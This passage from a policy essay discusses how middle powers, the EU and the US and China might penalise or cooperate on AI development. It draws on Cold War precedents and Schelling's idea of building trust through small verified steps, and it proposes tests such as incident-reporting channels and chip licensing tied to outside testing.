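Middle powers would have a better chance if they acted together. If US tariffs cost one country 10 units, and ten countries had agreed to share the damage equally, each would lose only 1. But sharing losses creates a new free-riding problem. The EU already has a law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, that lets it restrict trade and investment when another country uses economic pressure to change its policy. A qualified majority of member governments can approve its use, so one government that fears retaliation can't block it, but the preliminary steps can take about half a year.

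A coalition of this kind could probably set conditions for selling AI in its markets, but it would have much less influence over what the United States and China build for themselves. Their fear of each other is a more promising starting point for limiting what they build than penalties from anyone else, because if one commits a breach, the other can quickly do the same.

A shared fear may also help rivals cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent collisions between their ships and aircraft at sea, and those rules stayed in force through many other disputes. Neither agreement required a navy to give up its best weapons. By analogy, the two leading AI powers may find it easiest to cooperate against accidents and terrorists, since neither gains when the other loses control of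 a model.

A more ambitious agreement would have to proceed in smaller steps. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that two parties who can't trust each other with one large promise may manage a series of small ones. Suppose an AI agreement would be worth 15 units to each country, but either could gain 35 by cheating at the start, so neither could safely sign it. If they divided it into ten equal steps and checked each other after every step, cheating at the first step would gain only 3.5 units and forfeit all 15.

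Cheating becomes tempting again near the end. With two steps left, a country expects only 3 more units from staying honest, less than the 3.5 it could gain by cheating. Each country can foresee this and may decide to cheat earlier. Renewing the agreement regularly, with no planned last step, would reduce this problem.

For AI, the countries might begin by defining incidents and practicing an alert. They could then exchange test results for old models, let experts from each side watch a test in the other country, and report planned training runs above a high threshold. They would agree to limits last. The approach would fail if a single undetected violation could give one country a decisive lead, because nothing that country could lose later would outweigh the gain.

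### What would show that penalties can work

The incident channel offers the earliest test. The two governments could publish what counts as an incident and how soon each must report one to the other. If one then reported an embarrassing accident involving its own model, and the other helped contain it instead of exploiting it, that would be good evidence that shared danger can outweigh rivalry. If either learned of a serious incident mainly from the press or its own spies, that would count against the channel.

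Chip rules could provide another test. The US government could offer chip licences to foreign data centres whose Chinese customers accept outside testing, and withdraw the licences if those customers refuse. If Chinese developers changed their testing to keep access to the chips, this would show that chip rules can lead to safer conduct as well as slow a competitor.

The EU would show that it is willing to use the AI Act's penalties against a great power by restricting a popular American model that broke the law and keeping the restriction in place after a threat of tariffs. Other developers would have reason to take the law seriously if the Commission lifted the restriction once the developer had fixed the model, but not if it announced a fine and then reduced it under pressure.

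None of these would show that a great power can be stopped from building something it considers decisive for its security. Showing that would require the United States or China to accept an unfavourable finding, halt a valuable project, and let the other confirm that it had stopped.
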